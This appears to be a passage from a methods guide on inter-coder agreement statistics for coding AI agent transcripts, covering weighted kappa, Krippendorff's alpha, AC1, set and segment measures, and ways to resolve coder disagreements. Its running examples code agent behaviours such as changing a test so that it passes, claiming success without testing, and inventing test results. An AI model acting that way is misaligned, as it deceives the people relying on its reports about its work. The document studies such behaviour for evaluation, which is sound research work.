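The measures so far treat every disagreement as equally serious. That suits codes without an order, but the team could instead rate each transcript on a three-step scale: the agent tested the final version, tested only an earlier version, or never tested. Confusing the first and last steps is then worse than confusing neighbours. Weighted kappa, which Cohen published in 1968, takes this into account:

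κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ × oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ × eᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of units that A put on step i and B on step j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that disagreement, which is 0 when i = j. Linear weights grow in proportion to the distance between the steps, so on a three-step scale they are ½ for neighbouring steps and 1 for the two ends. Quadratic weights are the squares of these, ¼ and 1.

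Suppose A and B rate 100 transcripts on a three-step scale. They choose the same step for 78, differ by one step on 20 and by two steps on 2. A uses the three steps 60, 20 and 20 times, and B uses them 56, 24 and 20 times. Ordinary κ is 0.62. With linear weights, the observed disagreement is (20 × ½ + 2 × 1) / 100 = 0.12 and the expected disagreement is 0.404, so κ_w = 0.70. Quadratic weights give 0.78. Because the choice of weights changes the result by 0.08 here, readers can't properly interpret a "weighted kappa" if the paper doesn't name the weights.

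α can do the same for any number of coders. Its general form replaces "same or different" with a distance between labels. Dₒ is then the average distance between labels given to the same unit, and Dₑ is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole pool. For ranks, Krippendorff bases the distance on how many labels lie between the two, so two steps are far apart if coders often used the steps in between. In an example with four observers and some missing labels, α is 0.743 if the labels are unordered codes, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are numbers with equal spacing.

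For scores on a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, a team can use α calculated from squared differences between scores, or an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between units. An ordinary correlation is not enough because, as James notes, two coders' scores can correlate perfectly even when one coder always scores higher.

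### Several codes per unit

If a transcript can have several codes, the simplest solution is to calculate a separate κ for each code. This shows which codebook entries need work, whereas an average over all the codes can hide low agreement on one of them. Artstein and Poesio describe a study of dialogue in which coders could mark each function of an utterance separately. Agreement on Fleiss' measure ranged from 0.76 for answers to 0.15 for statements that commit the speaker to a future action.

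A team that wants one number for the whole set of codes can use α with a distance between sets. The Jaccard distance between coder A's set and coder B's set is

d_J = 1 − (codes in both sets) / (codes in either set)

Suppose A gives a transcript the codes "claims success without testing" and "misreads the bug report", and B gives it only the first. They share one of the two codes, so d_J is ½. MASI ("Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items") multiplies d_J by a second factor, which is 0 for identical sets, 1/3 if one set contains the other, 2/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 1 if they share nothing. The MASI distance here is ½ × 1/3 = 1/6. If B had also given a second code, different from A's, d_J would be 2/3 and the MASI distance 4/9. The MASI distance is thus smaller when a coder overlooks a code than when they choose a different one.

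The definition is ambiguous when one coder assigns no codes, because an empty set is contained in every other set but has no codes in common with it. The team can avoid this with a "none of these" label. It should also choose the distance before seeing any results. Artstein and Poesio point out that several distances are defensible and that each gives a different α for the same labels.

### When coders mark the episodes themselves

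The calculations above assume that both coders received the same list of units. If they first have to decide where an episode begins and ends, they can disagree about that too. Suppose A marks messages 21 to 40 of a 100-message transcript as an episode of unreliable verification, and B marks messages 23 to 42. If the team counts only exact matches, the coders don't agree on any episode. If the team compares whether each coder placed each message inside an episode, they agree on 96 out of 100 messages and κ is 0.88. The message-level comparison better reflects how much the coders' episodes overlap, but labels on single messages can't distinguish one long episode from two adjacent ones.

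Calculating κ directly on segment boundaries heavily penalizes near misses. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two coders divide a text of 50 utterances into segments, and their placements of one boundary differ by a single utterance. They agree on 96% of utterances, but the chance-corrected value is only 0.65.

Krippendorff's α_U, a version of α for marked segments, penalizes larger mismatches more by squaring the length of each part that only one coder marked. In the example, only one coder marked the two messages at each end, so the disagreement is 2² + 2² = 8. If B had missed the whole episode, it would be 20² = 400. α_U does not allow overlap between episodes marked by the same coder. Another measure, gamma (γ), finds the best pairing between the two coders' episodes and then scores differences in both position and code, with a correction for chance. The University of Pennsylvania's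 *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page provides software for α_U and for a version of α that handles several labels per unit.

Often a team mainly wants to know whether both coders found the same episodes. It can set a matching rule, such as an overlap of at least half, and calculate

F₁ = 2d / (2d + b + c)

where d is the number of episodes that both coders found, and b and c are the numbers that only A or only B found. With 30 shared episodes, 6 found only by A and 14 only by B, F₁ is 60/80 = 0.75. The formula has no place for "neither coder found anything", because nobody can list all the places where an episode might have been. If there are very many such places, ordinary κ approaches this same ratio, which radiologists use under the name of free-response kappa. Agreement on which code an episode deserves needs a separate figure. That figure covers only the episodes both coders found,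 so a team should always publish it together with F₁.

### Matching the measure to the data

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement figure. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so the share does not describe the whole field. Some agent benchmarks also score every run with one fixed rule, so there is no second coder to compare.

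Caban and three language models coded the papers independently. They agreed well on whether a paper reported a measure of coder agreement (α = 0.834), but less on whether the measure suited the data. Depending on the rater, between 60.7% and 84.4% of papers had an unsuitable, incomplete or missing measure. However, Caban's rule that Cohen's κ requires the same two coders on every unit is easy to apply. If people take turns as "coder A", the codes under that label mix several people's habits.

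| Data | Measure |
|---|---|
| Same two coders, one unordered code per unit | Cohen's κ; Scott's π or α to test the codebook for use by others |
| Three or more coders, or coders who take turns, with equal numbers of labels per unit | Fleiss' kappa or α |
| Missing labels | α |
| Ordered scale | Weighted κ for two coders, otherwise α with ordinal distances |
| Numerical scores | α with interval distances, or an ICC |
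| Several codes per unit | κ or α for each code; α with MASI for the whole set |
| Episodes that coders mark themselves | α_U or γ; F₁ for whether both coders found them |

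## What does an agreement score show, and when does it mislead?

In the running example, coders A and B gave the same label to 85% of the transcripts, and both κ and α came to about 0.625. Researchers usually compare κ or α with a published threshold.

### Where the thresholds come from

The most widely used scale is the one that Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, attached to κ:

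| κ | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| Below 0.00 | Poor |

Landis and Koch labelled ranges of κ so that they could describe agreement consistently in one set of data. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had each sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, which works out to κ values of about 0.21 and 0.30. The paper calls its divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offers them only as benchmarks for this example. By 2019 it had roughly 46,000 citations on Google Scholar, according to McDonald and colleagues.

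Krippendorff's limits are stricter. In a passage that McDonald and colleagues quote, he writes that it is customary to require an α of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit where tentative conclusions are acceptable. Since α is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, firm conclusions allow at most a fifth of the disagreement expected by chance, and tentative ones allow a third. The limits are this high because agreement above chance proves very little. Artstein and Poesio explain that researchers measure reliability to make sure that coders do not stray far from perfect agreement.

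These limits have a better rationale than the Landis and Koch labels because they depend on how firm a conclusion the researcher wants to draw, but the exact values are still a convention. The running example's score of 0.625 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but too low for even tentative use under these limits. Scores just above and just below a cut-off also differ very little. Artstein and Poesio constructed a table of 100 utterances for which π is 0.7995 and κ is 0.8013, so the same labels fail the 0.8 cut-off on one measure and pass it on the other.

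It makes more sense to judge agreement by what the team wants to claim. Coder A's labels put the rate of "claims success without testing" at 25%, and B's put it at 30%. If the team wants to show that the agent does this in more than one transcript in ten, the coding is probably good enough, because both coders applied the label to the same 20% of transcripts. But if A codes one agent's transcripts and B codes another's, a difference of five percentage points between the agents could come entirely from the coders. McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers name a target value and justify it before the analysis, which at least stops them from choosing whichever scale makes their result look best.

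### A rare code

Suppose A and B also code the same 200 transcripts for a second behaviour, "changes a test so that it passes". Both say yes on 2 transcripts, each says yes alone on 5, and neither says yes on the remaining 188. The common measures give very different results. The last column of the table shows what each measure would give, on average, if each coder had picked seven transcripts at random.

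| Measure | Result | Chance agreement (Pₑ) | Result for random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.95 | no correction | 0.93 |
| Cohen's κ | 0.26 | 0.932 | 0.00 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.86 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.068 | 0.93 |
| Agreement on positive cases | 0.29 | no correction | 0.04 |

Percent agreement is high because of the 188 transcripts that neither coder flagged. Agreement on positive cases leaves those transcripts out. It is the F₁ from the previous section, and here it is 4/14, which means that when one coder flagged a transcript, the other also flagged it only two times in seven.

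κ is low because two coders who each say no 96.5% of the time would agree on 93.2% of transcripts by chance, which leaves little room to do better. Artstein and Poesio show that when both coders say yes equally often, κ is the agreement on positive cases minus a small correction. Here that is 2/7 − 5/193, where the second fraction is the share of A's no labels to which B said yes. For a rare code, κ therefore mostly reflects whether the coders find the same cases.

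In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low κ a paradox. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* discusses the problem for tables with two codes. A and B's 95% agreement gives a κ of only 0.26 because the code is rare. If each had applied the code to half of the transcripts, the same agreement would have given 0.90.

Prevalence-adjusted kappa removes the effect by fixing chance agreement at one half. With two codes, it equals the coefficient S and comes to 2Pₒ − 1, so it only rescales percent agreement. Its value of 0.90 is what κ would be if the behaviour were common and the coders still disagreed on only ten transcripts. They would probably disagree on more, because all ten disagreements here concern transcripts in which at least one coder thought they saw the behaviour, and there would be more such transcripts.

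The statistician Kilem Gwet, who proposed AC1, argues in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* that coders recognise textbook cases and guess only on hard ones, so only the hard cases can produce agreement by chance. κ's chance term, by contrast, treats every label as if the two coders had assigned it independently. Nobody can observe which transcripts were hard, so Gwet estimates their share from the labels as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of yes labels. This estimate is 1 when half the labels are yes and close to 0 when the code is very rare. In the example it is 0.135. Coders who guess by tossing a coin agree half the time, so chance agreement is half of 0.135, or 0.068, and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068) = 0.95. The correction shrinks as the code gets rarer, so for a rare code AC1 is almost equal to percent agreement.

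### Does kappa mislead, or do its substitutes?

Supporters of AC1 think κ misleads. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compares the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, yet κ for one pair was only 0.565. AC1 for that pair was 0.757, which Wongpakaran and colleagues consider closer to the raters' actual agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a measure such as AC1 whenever one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases. That rule would cover most behaviour codes in AI evaluations, even "claims success without testing", for which AC1 is 0.75 and κ is 0.625.

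Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that Gwet's chance term, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two independent coders *disagree*. In the example of A and B, the chance terms of κ and AC1 add up to 1. If percent agreement stays the same, AC1 therefore rises as a code gets rarer, even though high agreement is then easier to reach by chance. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76 and κ is −0.11. If A and B had each flagged seven transcripts with none in common, AC1 would still have been 0.92.

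Vach and Gerke also object to using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1. Wongpakaran and colleagues did this when they moved the pair above from "moderate" to "substantial". The scale was meant for κ, and AC1 is nearly always higher. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a use of its own, with its own scale.

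Suppose two coders each recognise 90% of the real cases of a behaviour and wrongly flag 2% of the other transcripts, and that their errors are unrelated. If half of all transcripts contain the behaviour, κ and AC1 are both 0.78. If only 2% contain it, κ falls to 0.42 and AC1 rises to 0.95. The coders are equally skilled in both cases, so κ is misleading as a measure of skill. But their yes labels are much less reliable when the behaviour is rare, with 52% of them wrong, compared with about 2% when it is common.

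The high AC1 is also informative. In the rare case, each coder labels nearly 98% of all transcripts correctly, compared with 94% in the common one. That accuracy matters to a team that wants to discard uneventful transcripts. But a team that reports how often agents tamper with tests, or quotes examples of it, depends on the yes labels. For that purpose, AC1, prevalence-adjusted kappa and percent agreement are all misleading, because coders who never opened a transcript could score 0.86 or more on each of them. Artstein and Poesio similarly call the low κ on rare codes justified, because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart.

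The rate also looks more certain than it is. A and B each flagged seven transcripts, so they appear to agree on a rate of 3.5%. But they both flagged only two of the same transcripts (1%), and twelve (6%) have at least one yes label. The true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 6%, even before allowing for cases that both coders missed.

κ has a weakness here that its defenders should admit: the estimate depends on very few transcripts. If B had said yes to one more of the transcripts that A flagged, κ would have been 0.38. If B had said no to one of the two shared cases, it would have been 0.13. The corrected standard error is 0.16, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.58, and with so few positive cases even that is a rough guide. A rule of thumb in ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a qualitative coding program, asks for enough cases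 of each code to produce at least five agreements by chance. For "claims success without testing", 200 transcripts produce 15. For a code that each coder applies to 3.5% of transcripts, the team would need about 4,100.

Most teams can't read that many transcripts, but they can give the coders extra ones that are likely to show the behaviour, such as every transcript in which the agent edited a test file. This gives a much better idea of whether the coders recognise the behaviour. The κ from such a sample applies only to that sample, because the behaviour is more common there than in ordinary transcripts.

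Other agreement measures are unlikely to settle the argument. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison in which twenty measures gave significantly different results for the same data.

### Publish the counts for each code

A single score for a whole codebook can hide low agreement on a rare code like this one. Suppose a codebook has ten codes, and for each of the first nine, both coders say yes on 54 of the 200 transcripts, each alone says yes on 6, and neither does on 134. The κ for each of those codes is 0.86. The tenth is the rare code, with a κ of 0.26. The average κ is 0.80. If the team instead pools all 2,000 yes-or-no decisions and calculates one κ, it gets 0.85. Leaving out the tenth code would raise that only to 0.86, because a rare code adds so few yes labels that it barely affects the pooled result. In an evaluation, the rare codes may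 be the ones readers care about most, such as cheating or sabotage.

Reporting κ for each code solves part of the problem, but readers who prefer another measure cannot work it out from κ alone. They can if the team publishes the counts:

| Code | Both yes | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims success without testing | 40 | 10 | 20 | 130 |
| Changes a test so that it passes | 2 | 5 | 5 | 188 |

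Every measure in this section can be calculated from these four numbers, so the team can publish without first settling the dispute over AC1. The counts also show how the coders disagree, which no single coefficient does. In the first row, B says yes alone twice as often as A, so B may be reading the definition more broadly, which calls for a clearer boundary in the codebook. In the second row, neither coder says yes more often, but they flag different transcripts, which suggests that both are overlooking cases or guessing.

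Landis and Koch print the full tables for the two neurologists, so readers can see that the one in Winnipeg diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 84 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, while the one in New Orleans diagnosed it in only 44 of them. This detail is more useful to a clinician than the word "fair". Artstein likewise recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a coding scheme.

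When three coders apply a code, the team can publish how many transcripts received zero, one, two and three yes labels. It should also publish each coder's total yes labels, because the four counts do not show whether one coder accounts for most of the disagreement.

### How coders can agree and be wrong

High agreement is evidence for a codebook only if the coders got their shared understanding from it. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, lists conditions that make agreement deceptively high, including choosing coders who know each other well or have a stake in the result, training them thoroughly without documenting the training, and letting them discuss the instructions or settle doubts by consensus. Artstein and Poesio add that long-term collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research, regardless of the written instructions.

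In AI evaluation, the people who wrote the codebook often do the coding as well. Suppose two such coders, A and B, once agreed that an agent has tested its work if it opened the finished web page and looked at it, but never added this to the codebook entry. They will code such transcripts the same way, which raises their κ, while a researcher elsewhere who has only the entry may code them differently. The κ then measures how well A and B agree with each other, not how well the codebook works for other people. A team that wants to show that its codebook works should give it to at least one person who took no part in writing it.

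Outside coders cannot correct a definition that misses the construct, the thing the team wants to measure. An agent might repair the date parsing, run one test of the login page and announce that the bug is gone. Under the revised entry for "claims success without testing", this agent does not get the code, because it ran the project's code after its last change. Careful coders will all agree on this, but if the team then writes that the agents without the code had checked their fixes, it will be wrong about this one.

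Efforts to improve agreement can make this worse. The quickest way to raise κ is to replace a judgement with something coders can look up, such as whether the agent ran any test. Coders will disagree more often about whether the test was relevant to the bug, but that is closer to what readers want to know. When a revised definition raises κ, the team should check that it still fits the claim they plan to make.

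Krippendorff ranks agreement between independent coders as stronger evidence than one coder's consistency over time, but weaker than accuracy, which is how well the codes match a trusted standard. Such a standard rarely exists, but evaluators of coding agents can sometimes create one for part of their data, for instance by running the relevant tests on the agent's final code to see whether a claim of success was true. The tests don't show whether the agent had good reason to make the claim.

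### The objection from interpretive research

Many qualitative researchers reject agreement scores. McDonald and colleagues studied papers published between 2016 and 2018 at CHI and CSCW, two conferences on how people use computers. Of the 251 qualitative papers that described their analysis, 32 reported an agreement score (12.7%, or about one in eight), although their abstract gives the share as "around 1/9". More than half the papers described a process for reaching agreement, such as meetings to refine the codes. Papers that mentioned a codebook reported scores more often (10 of 27) than papers that mentioned grounded theory (6 of 44).

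McDonald and colleagues defend many of the papers that report no agreement score. In grounded theory, codes are an interim step towards a theory, and none of the founding texts requires an agreement score. An ethnographer who has spent years in a community may understand field notes that a second coder could not interpret. Two researchers who read an interview differently may both have noticed something, and forcing them to agree would discard one reading. Some feminist researchers object more strongly, because requiring agreement can push aside the perspectives of people whom the usual categories already serve badly.

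In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) analysed 919 publications that cite McDonald's 2019 paper and closely read some of those from CHI and CSCW. They found that authors often combine a commitment to interpretation with expectations about coding, agreement and validation that come from a measurement tradition. They want researchers to explain how they arrived at their understanding and to rely less on what they call "pseudo-quantitative coding practices". Publications that cite a paper on agreement scores are more likely than others to discuss such scores, so the study can't show how common this combination is in qualitative research as a whole. The study does show that a paper that advised many researchers not to calculate agreement has become a standard reference for showing rigour.

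The reply to the objection is that a count is a different kind of claim. If a team writes that 27% of transcripts contain an unsupported claim of success, readers will take this as a fact about the agent and expect other people with the same codebook to find roughly the same number. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, hold that conclusions from coded data can be trusted only after researchers have shown that the data are reliable. McDonald and colleagues agree that there is a strong argument for agreement scores when findings depend on frequencies, and think scores may also help when a paper compares how common two topics are. They measured agreement themselves when selecting papers for their survey, a task they wanted to divide between two people, and reported a κ of 0.849.

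Their exception for yes-or-no coding is less convincing. They write that it probably needs only one coder, and they did not calculate agreement when they recorded whether papers mentioned particular methods. That is reasonable for looking up a term, but the need for a second coder depends on how much interpretation the decision requires. "Claims success without testing" is also a yes-or-no code, and A and B disagreed about it on 30 of 200 transcripts.

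Most studies of AI transcripts contain both kinds of work, and the objection and the reply apply to different parts of them. While the team is reading its first transcripts and wondering why agents stop testing, a κ would be of little use, and two conflicting explanations may be more useful than one agreed label. Once the team publishes a percentage, it needs to show that other coders would get a similar one. If it also wants to argue that agents give up on testing because the test runner fails to start, it can quote the passages that led it to think so and describe the transcripts that don't fit.

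## How should coders' disagreements be resolved?

Coders A and B disagreed about 30 of the 200 transcripts. To publish a rate or test an LLM annotator, the team needs one label for each transcript, or a good reason to leave some open. How the team should settle a disagreement depends on its cause, which they can identify only if the coders worked independently.

### Keeping the labels independent

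Krippendorff requires coders to apply the same instructions to the same material without discussing the task with each other. With AI transcripts, making sure that coders see the same material takes some care. If one coder's viewer hides long tool outputs and another's shows them in full, the first coder will miss tests that the second sees, and the team may blame the codebook for their disagreement.

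Each coder should read the transcripts in a separate random order, because coders get tired and their criteria drift. If two coders read in the same order and both become careless after transcript 150, they will overlook the same things and appear to agree. Random order also keeps these changes from coinciding with the switch from one agent's transcripts to another's, where they could be mistaken for a difference between the agents.

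Coders should not know what result the team expects. In the running example, the team should hide which model produced the transcript and whether the benchmark accepted the fix, because a coder who knows the fix failed may read "this should work" as a boast. *Ten practices for successful study coding in research syntheses* (Nelson, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) recommends assigning studies to coders at random, then adjusting the assignments so that nobody codes their own work or a close collaborator's. By the same reasoning, the people who built an agent should not code its transcripts.

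Coders shouldn't see each other's labels or a model's suggestions, since two people who start from the same draft are likely to repeat its errors. For research reviews, Nelson and colleagues accept an alternative in which a second person reads the study and checks the first person's codes. This catches mistakes, but it can't produce an agreement score because the second person has already seen those codes.

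Coders will have questions while they work. Nelson and colleagues suggest a team meeting every week or two, but insist that the coding remain independent. Coders could send their questions to someone who isn't coding, who replies to all the coders in writing. If a question reveals how a coder read a particular transcript, the team should remove that transcript from the agreement sample.

### Agreement before discussion

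When both coders have finished, somebody should lock their labels and calculate agreement before the coders compare notes. Halpin (2024), in *Inter Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, gives this job to a data manager who is not one of the coders. Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability* calls it circular to discuss each item first and then report high agreement.

A study of social work placements, *Placement educators’ perspectives of international social work students’ sociopragmatic communication skills*, reports agreement both before and after discussion. In the first round, coders labelled 20 quotes at four levels of detail. They agreed on between 55% and 75% of the quotes before discussion, depending on the level, and on 100% at every level afterwards. Coders who keep talking until they agree will reach 100% whether the coding system is good or bad. The second round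 is more informative. After the researchers changed the coding system, agreement before discussion was between 84% and 90%, though 20 quotes are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

A score calculated after discussion can show how many disagreements the coders settled. If A and B still differ on 2 of their 30 transcripts after an honest discussion, those two deserve a closer look. In *Application of the International Classification of Health Interventions for coding interventions*, a 2025 study of treatments for hearing loss, the researchers calculated agreement from the independent labels, reported separately how often the coders could find a consensus code, and recorded the reasons for each discrepancy.

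If agreement is too low, Halpin advises the coders to recode the same data with a revised codebook, repeating this until they reach a threshold set in advance. Halpin notes that Krippendorff would instead give the revised codebook to a new second coder who has not worked with the data. That is a better test of the codebook, because the original coders would partly be remembering what they had just agreed.

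A team that repeats rounds until one passes can also pass by luck, even with new transcripts each time. Suppose the true κ stays at 0.625 and each round uses 50 transcripts. A single round has roughly an 8% chance of scoring 0.8 or higher, but five rounds have about a 35% chance of producing at least one such score. A team that works in rounds, as the MAST team did, should publish the score from every round.

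### Why coders disagree

Before coders A and B meet, each can write down the passage they based their label on and how that passage fits the codebook entry. Halpin (2025), in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, recommends such independent notes so that coders commit to a reading before they hear a colleague's. The notes also help sort disagreements by cause.

**Slips** are oversights, such as when coder A doesn't notice that an agent ran a test in message 170 of 240. Coder B's note points to the message, and A checks it, which resolves the disagreement. Nelson and colleagues suggest sending coders a list of discrepancies so that they can check their own labels before they talk, after which a brief conversation is usually enough. The codebook entry stays as it is. If a coder keeps missing tests that agents run through a build script, that coder needs more training.

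Some disagreements come from vague definitions in the codebook. Suppose a team is coding claims of success, and many final reports say "this should fix the issue". Coder A treats "should" as a hedge and doesn't apply the code, while coder B does. Both have read the sentence carefully, so the problem is the definition. The team decides that "should" alone is not a hedge, because a developer would normally take the sentence to mean that the job is done, and adds this to the definition with an example.

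Coders sometimes disagree because the codebook lacks a code that fits. Suppose an agent reports that "all 14 tests pass" but never ran any. Coder A chooses "misreports test result", which was written for agents that ran a test and lied about the outcome. Coder B chooses "claims success without testing". Neither code describes an invented result, so the team adds the code "invents a test result" and tells coders to use it instead of the other two. Since an invented result is also a claim without a test, the team should report the rates of "invents a test result" and "claims success without testing" side by side.

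Coders sometimes disagree because the transcript contains too little evidence. Suppose an agent runs a script called "check.sh", but the transcript includes neither the script nor its output. Coder A assumes that the script ran the tests, and Coder B assumes that it didn't. A copy of the project might settle the question, but more discussion won't. If no copy exists, the right label is "cannot tell". *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity, where there is too little context to settle what was meant, from vagueness, where the concept is poorly defined. The distinction is useful here because a better definition in the codebook would not reveal what the script did.

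Some disagreements are differences of judgement. For example, an agent might end with "I'm happy with how this turned out." One coder reads this as a claim that the code works, and another reads it as a comment on the code's style. Each understands the other's reading, but neither changes their mind. A rule for this sentence would make the labels match without resolving the disagreement, so it is better to record both labels.

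Third Bit suggests a "borderline" category for cases without a consensus. That is better than forcing an answer, but a single category would mix transcripts that lack evidence with those that coders interpret differently. Keeping better records can reduce only the first group.

Suppose the 30 disagreements break down as follows. The table also includes the transcripts A and B agreed on, because some of those labels have to change too.

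| Original labels | Transcripts | Final: yes | Final: no | Cannot tell | Both labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coders yes | 40 | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both coders no | 130 | 2 | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| Slip | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague definition | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient evidence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Difference of judgement | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
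| **Total** | **200** | **57** | **137** | **4** | **2** |

The team can report a rate of at least 28.5%, or 31.5% if all six open cases count as yes.

### When to recode earlier transcripts

Correcting a slip affects one transcript, but changing a definition can affect any of them. When the team broadens a code, as it did earlier to cover outdated tests, coders need to recheck only the transcripts labeled "no" for that code. When it narrows a code, they need to recheck only those labeled "yes". A new code could apply to any transcript, so they need to check the whole set. If the team only adds an example that illustrates the existing rule, nothing needs recoding.

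Changing a code can also affect transcripts on which the coders agreed. The decision about "should" broadened the code, so the team searched the 130 agreed no labels for similar wording and found two that B had not flagged. The team also moved two of the 40 agreed yes labels to the new code for invented results.

Halpin lets coders return only to the passages that a revision affects, if they can identify those passages. A text search can find the word "should", but no search will find every way of claiming success, so some revisions require a full second reading. Halpin also recommends an audit trail that records the date, content and reason for each change, so that a team can tell which version of the definition a coder used for a given label.

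### Who makes the final decision

Most teams discuss their differences until they agree. This lets coders explain what they saw, and is the best way to discover that a definition is vague. But the person who persuades the others may not be the one who read the transcript correctly. Halpin describes a project in which a senior researcher and a medical illustrator coded interviews with cancer patients together. The illustrator often deferred to the researcher, and the final codes tended to follow the researcher's interpretation. On another project, coders gave way on one passage to gain support on another, and rarely wrote this down. Both examples come from Halpin's own teams, so they show that these things happen but not how often.

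Some precautions take little effort. Halpin suggests comparing codes without names attached, rotating who leads the meeting and asking someone to argue against the prevailing view. In the running example, the less senior coder could speak first, and the team could count how often each coder's label is adopted. If A's label is adopted in 27 of 30 disagreements, the team should check whether A was right that often.

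A third person can settle the cases that two coders cannot. This adjudicator should see both labels and the reasons for them, but not the coders' names. Adjudication is quick and fairly consistent, but it can replace two people's disagreement with one person's opinion. In *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence* (2026), two student assistants divided 5,190 written answers about dieting into coding units. They disagreed on 391 answers (κ = 0.47), and the first author decided all of them. There is no agreement figure for the author's decisions. To get one, a second adjudicator could decide a random sample of such cases without seeing the first one's verdicts.

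With three or more coders, a team can take a majority vote. This avoids pressure and bargaining, but it doesn't take the coders' reasons into account. Halpin quotes Krippendorff's warning that a majority vote may make researchers feel better about their data but does not change the measured reliability. Voting also works badly for behaviour that is easy to miss. Suppose each of three coders independently notices 60% of the real cases and never raises a false alarm. A majority vote will find 65% of the cases, whereas checking every transcript that at least one coder flagged will find 94%.

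Delphi rounds, a method from expert forecasting, are meant to let coders exchange reasons without social pressure. The coders label separately, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's labels and reasons, and label again, usually for two or three rounds. Nobody knows which argument came from the senior researcher. But coders still see which view is more popular and may drift towards it, and they can't question each other directly. The method is also slow, so it makes more sense for a few important transcripts than for hundreds of routine ones.

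A team can use different methods for different kinds of disagreement. The two coders can fix slips between themselves. Changes to a definition should go to everyone who will use the codebook, and an adjudicator can decide cases that remain unresolved. When coders differ in judgement, the team can use any of these methods to settle on a label, but none will reveal a correct answer.

### How a study of program repair settled its labels

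Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, asked three language models to fix 832 bugs in Java programs. The models also had to produce supporting material, such as a prediction of which lines a test would execute or an extra test that exposed the bug. Cai and colleagues called faults in the fix "repair hallucinations" and faults in the supporting material "understanding hallucinations".

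Two of the researchers, who had three to five years of Java experience, independently examined 812 sampled outputs and described the faults in their own words. The team merged these descriptions into a preliminary codebook and compared the two sets of labels. The initial κ was 0.82 for repair hallucinations but 0.49 for understanding hallucinations. The two coders settled their differences in face-to-face sessions with two more experienced colleagues, and assigned a final label only once they agreed. The team then finalised the categories and applied them to all the sampled cases.

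Cai and colleagues reported the two initial scores separately, which shows that one set of labels was much less reliable than the other. The coders labelled the outputs before the codebook existed, so the scores don't measure how well other people could use it. The scores also depend on how the team merged the descriptions, since notes such as "edits the wrong function" and "misses the cause" count as agreement only if they fall under the same broad category.

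The procedure Cai and colleagues describe has no second round of independent coding with the finished codebook, so it is unclear how much the discussions improved the understanding labels. The breakdown of understanding faults therefore deserves less weight, including the finding that 46 of 185 faulty extra tests left out a condition needed to trigger the bug. The breakdown of repair hallucinations, 45.9% of which came from locating the cause of the bug incorrectly, has better support. Because every final label required agreement, the procedure also could not record that two competent programmers might read a case differently.

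### Disagreement worth keeping

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers too often treat differences between annotators' labels as noise. She uses "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that only one view can be right. In one of her examples, the reply to "Everything ok?" is "I'm just mad at my agent", which readers can reasonably take as a yes or a no. Plank asks researchers to publish each annotator's labels for at least part of the data, and to compare models with the spread of human answers as well as the most common one. She acknowledges that separating errors from real variation is still difficult.

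*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how much safety ratings can vary. The researchers had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A safety expert also gave each conversation a gold label, which a pool of five experts checked. The majority of the raters disagreed with the gold label on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of the conversations, and only the majority did in 4%.

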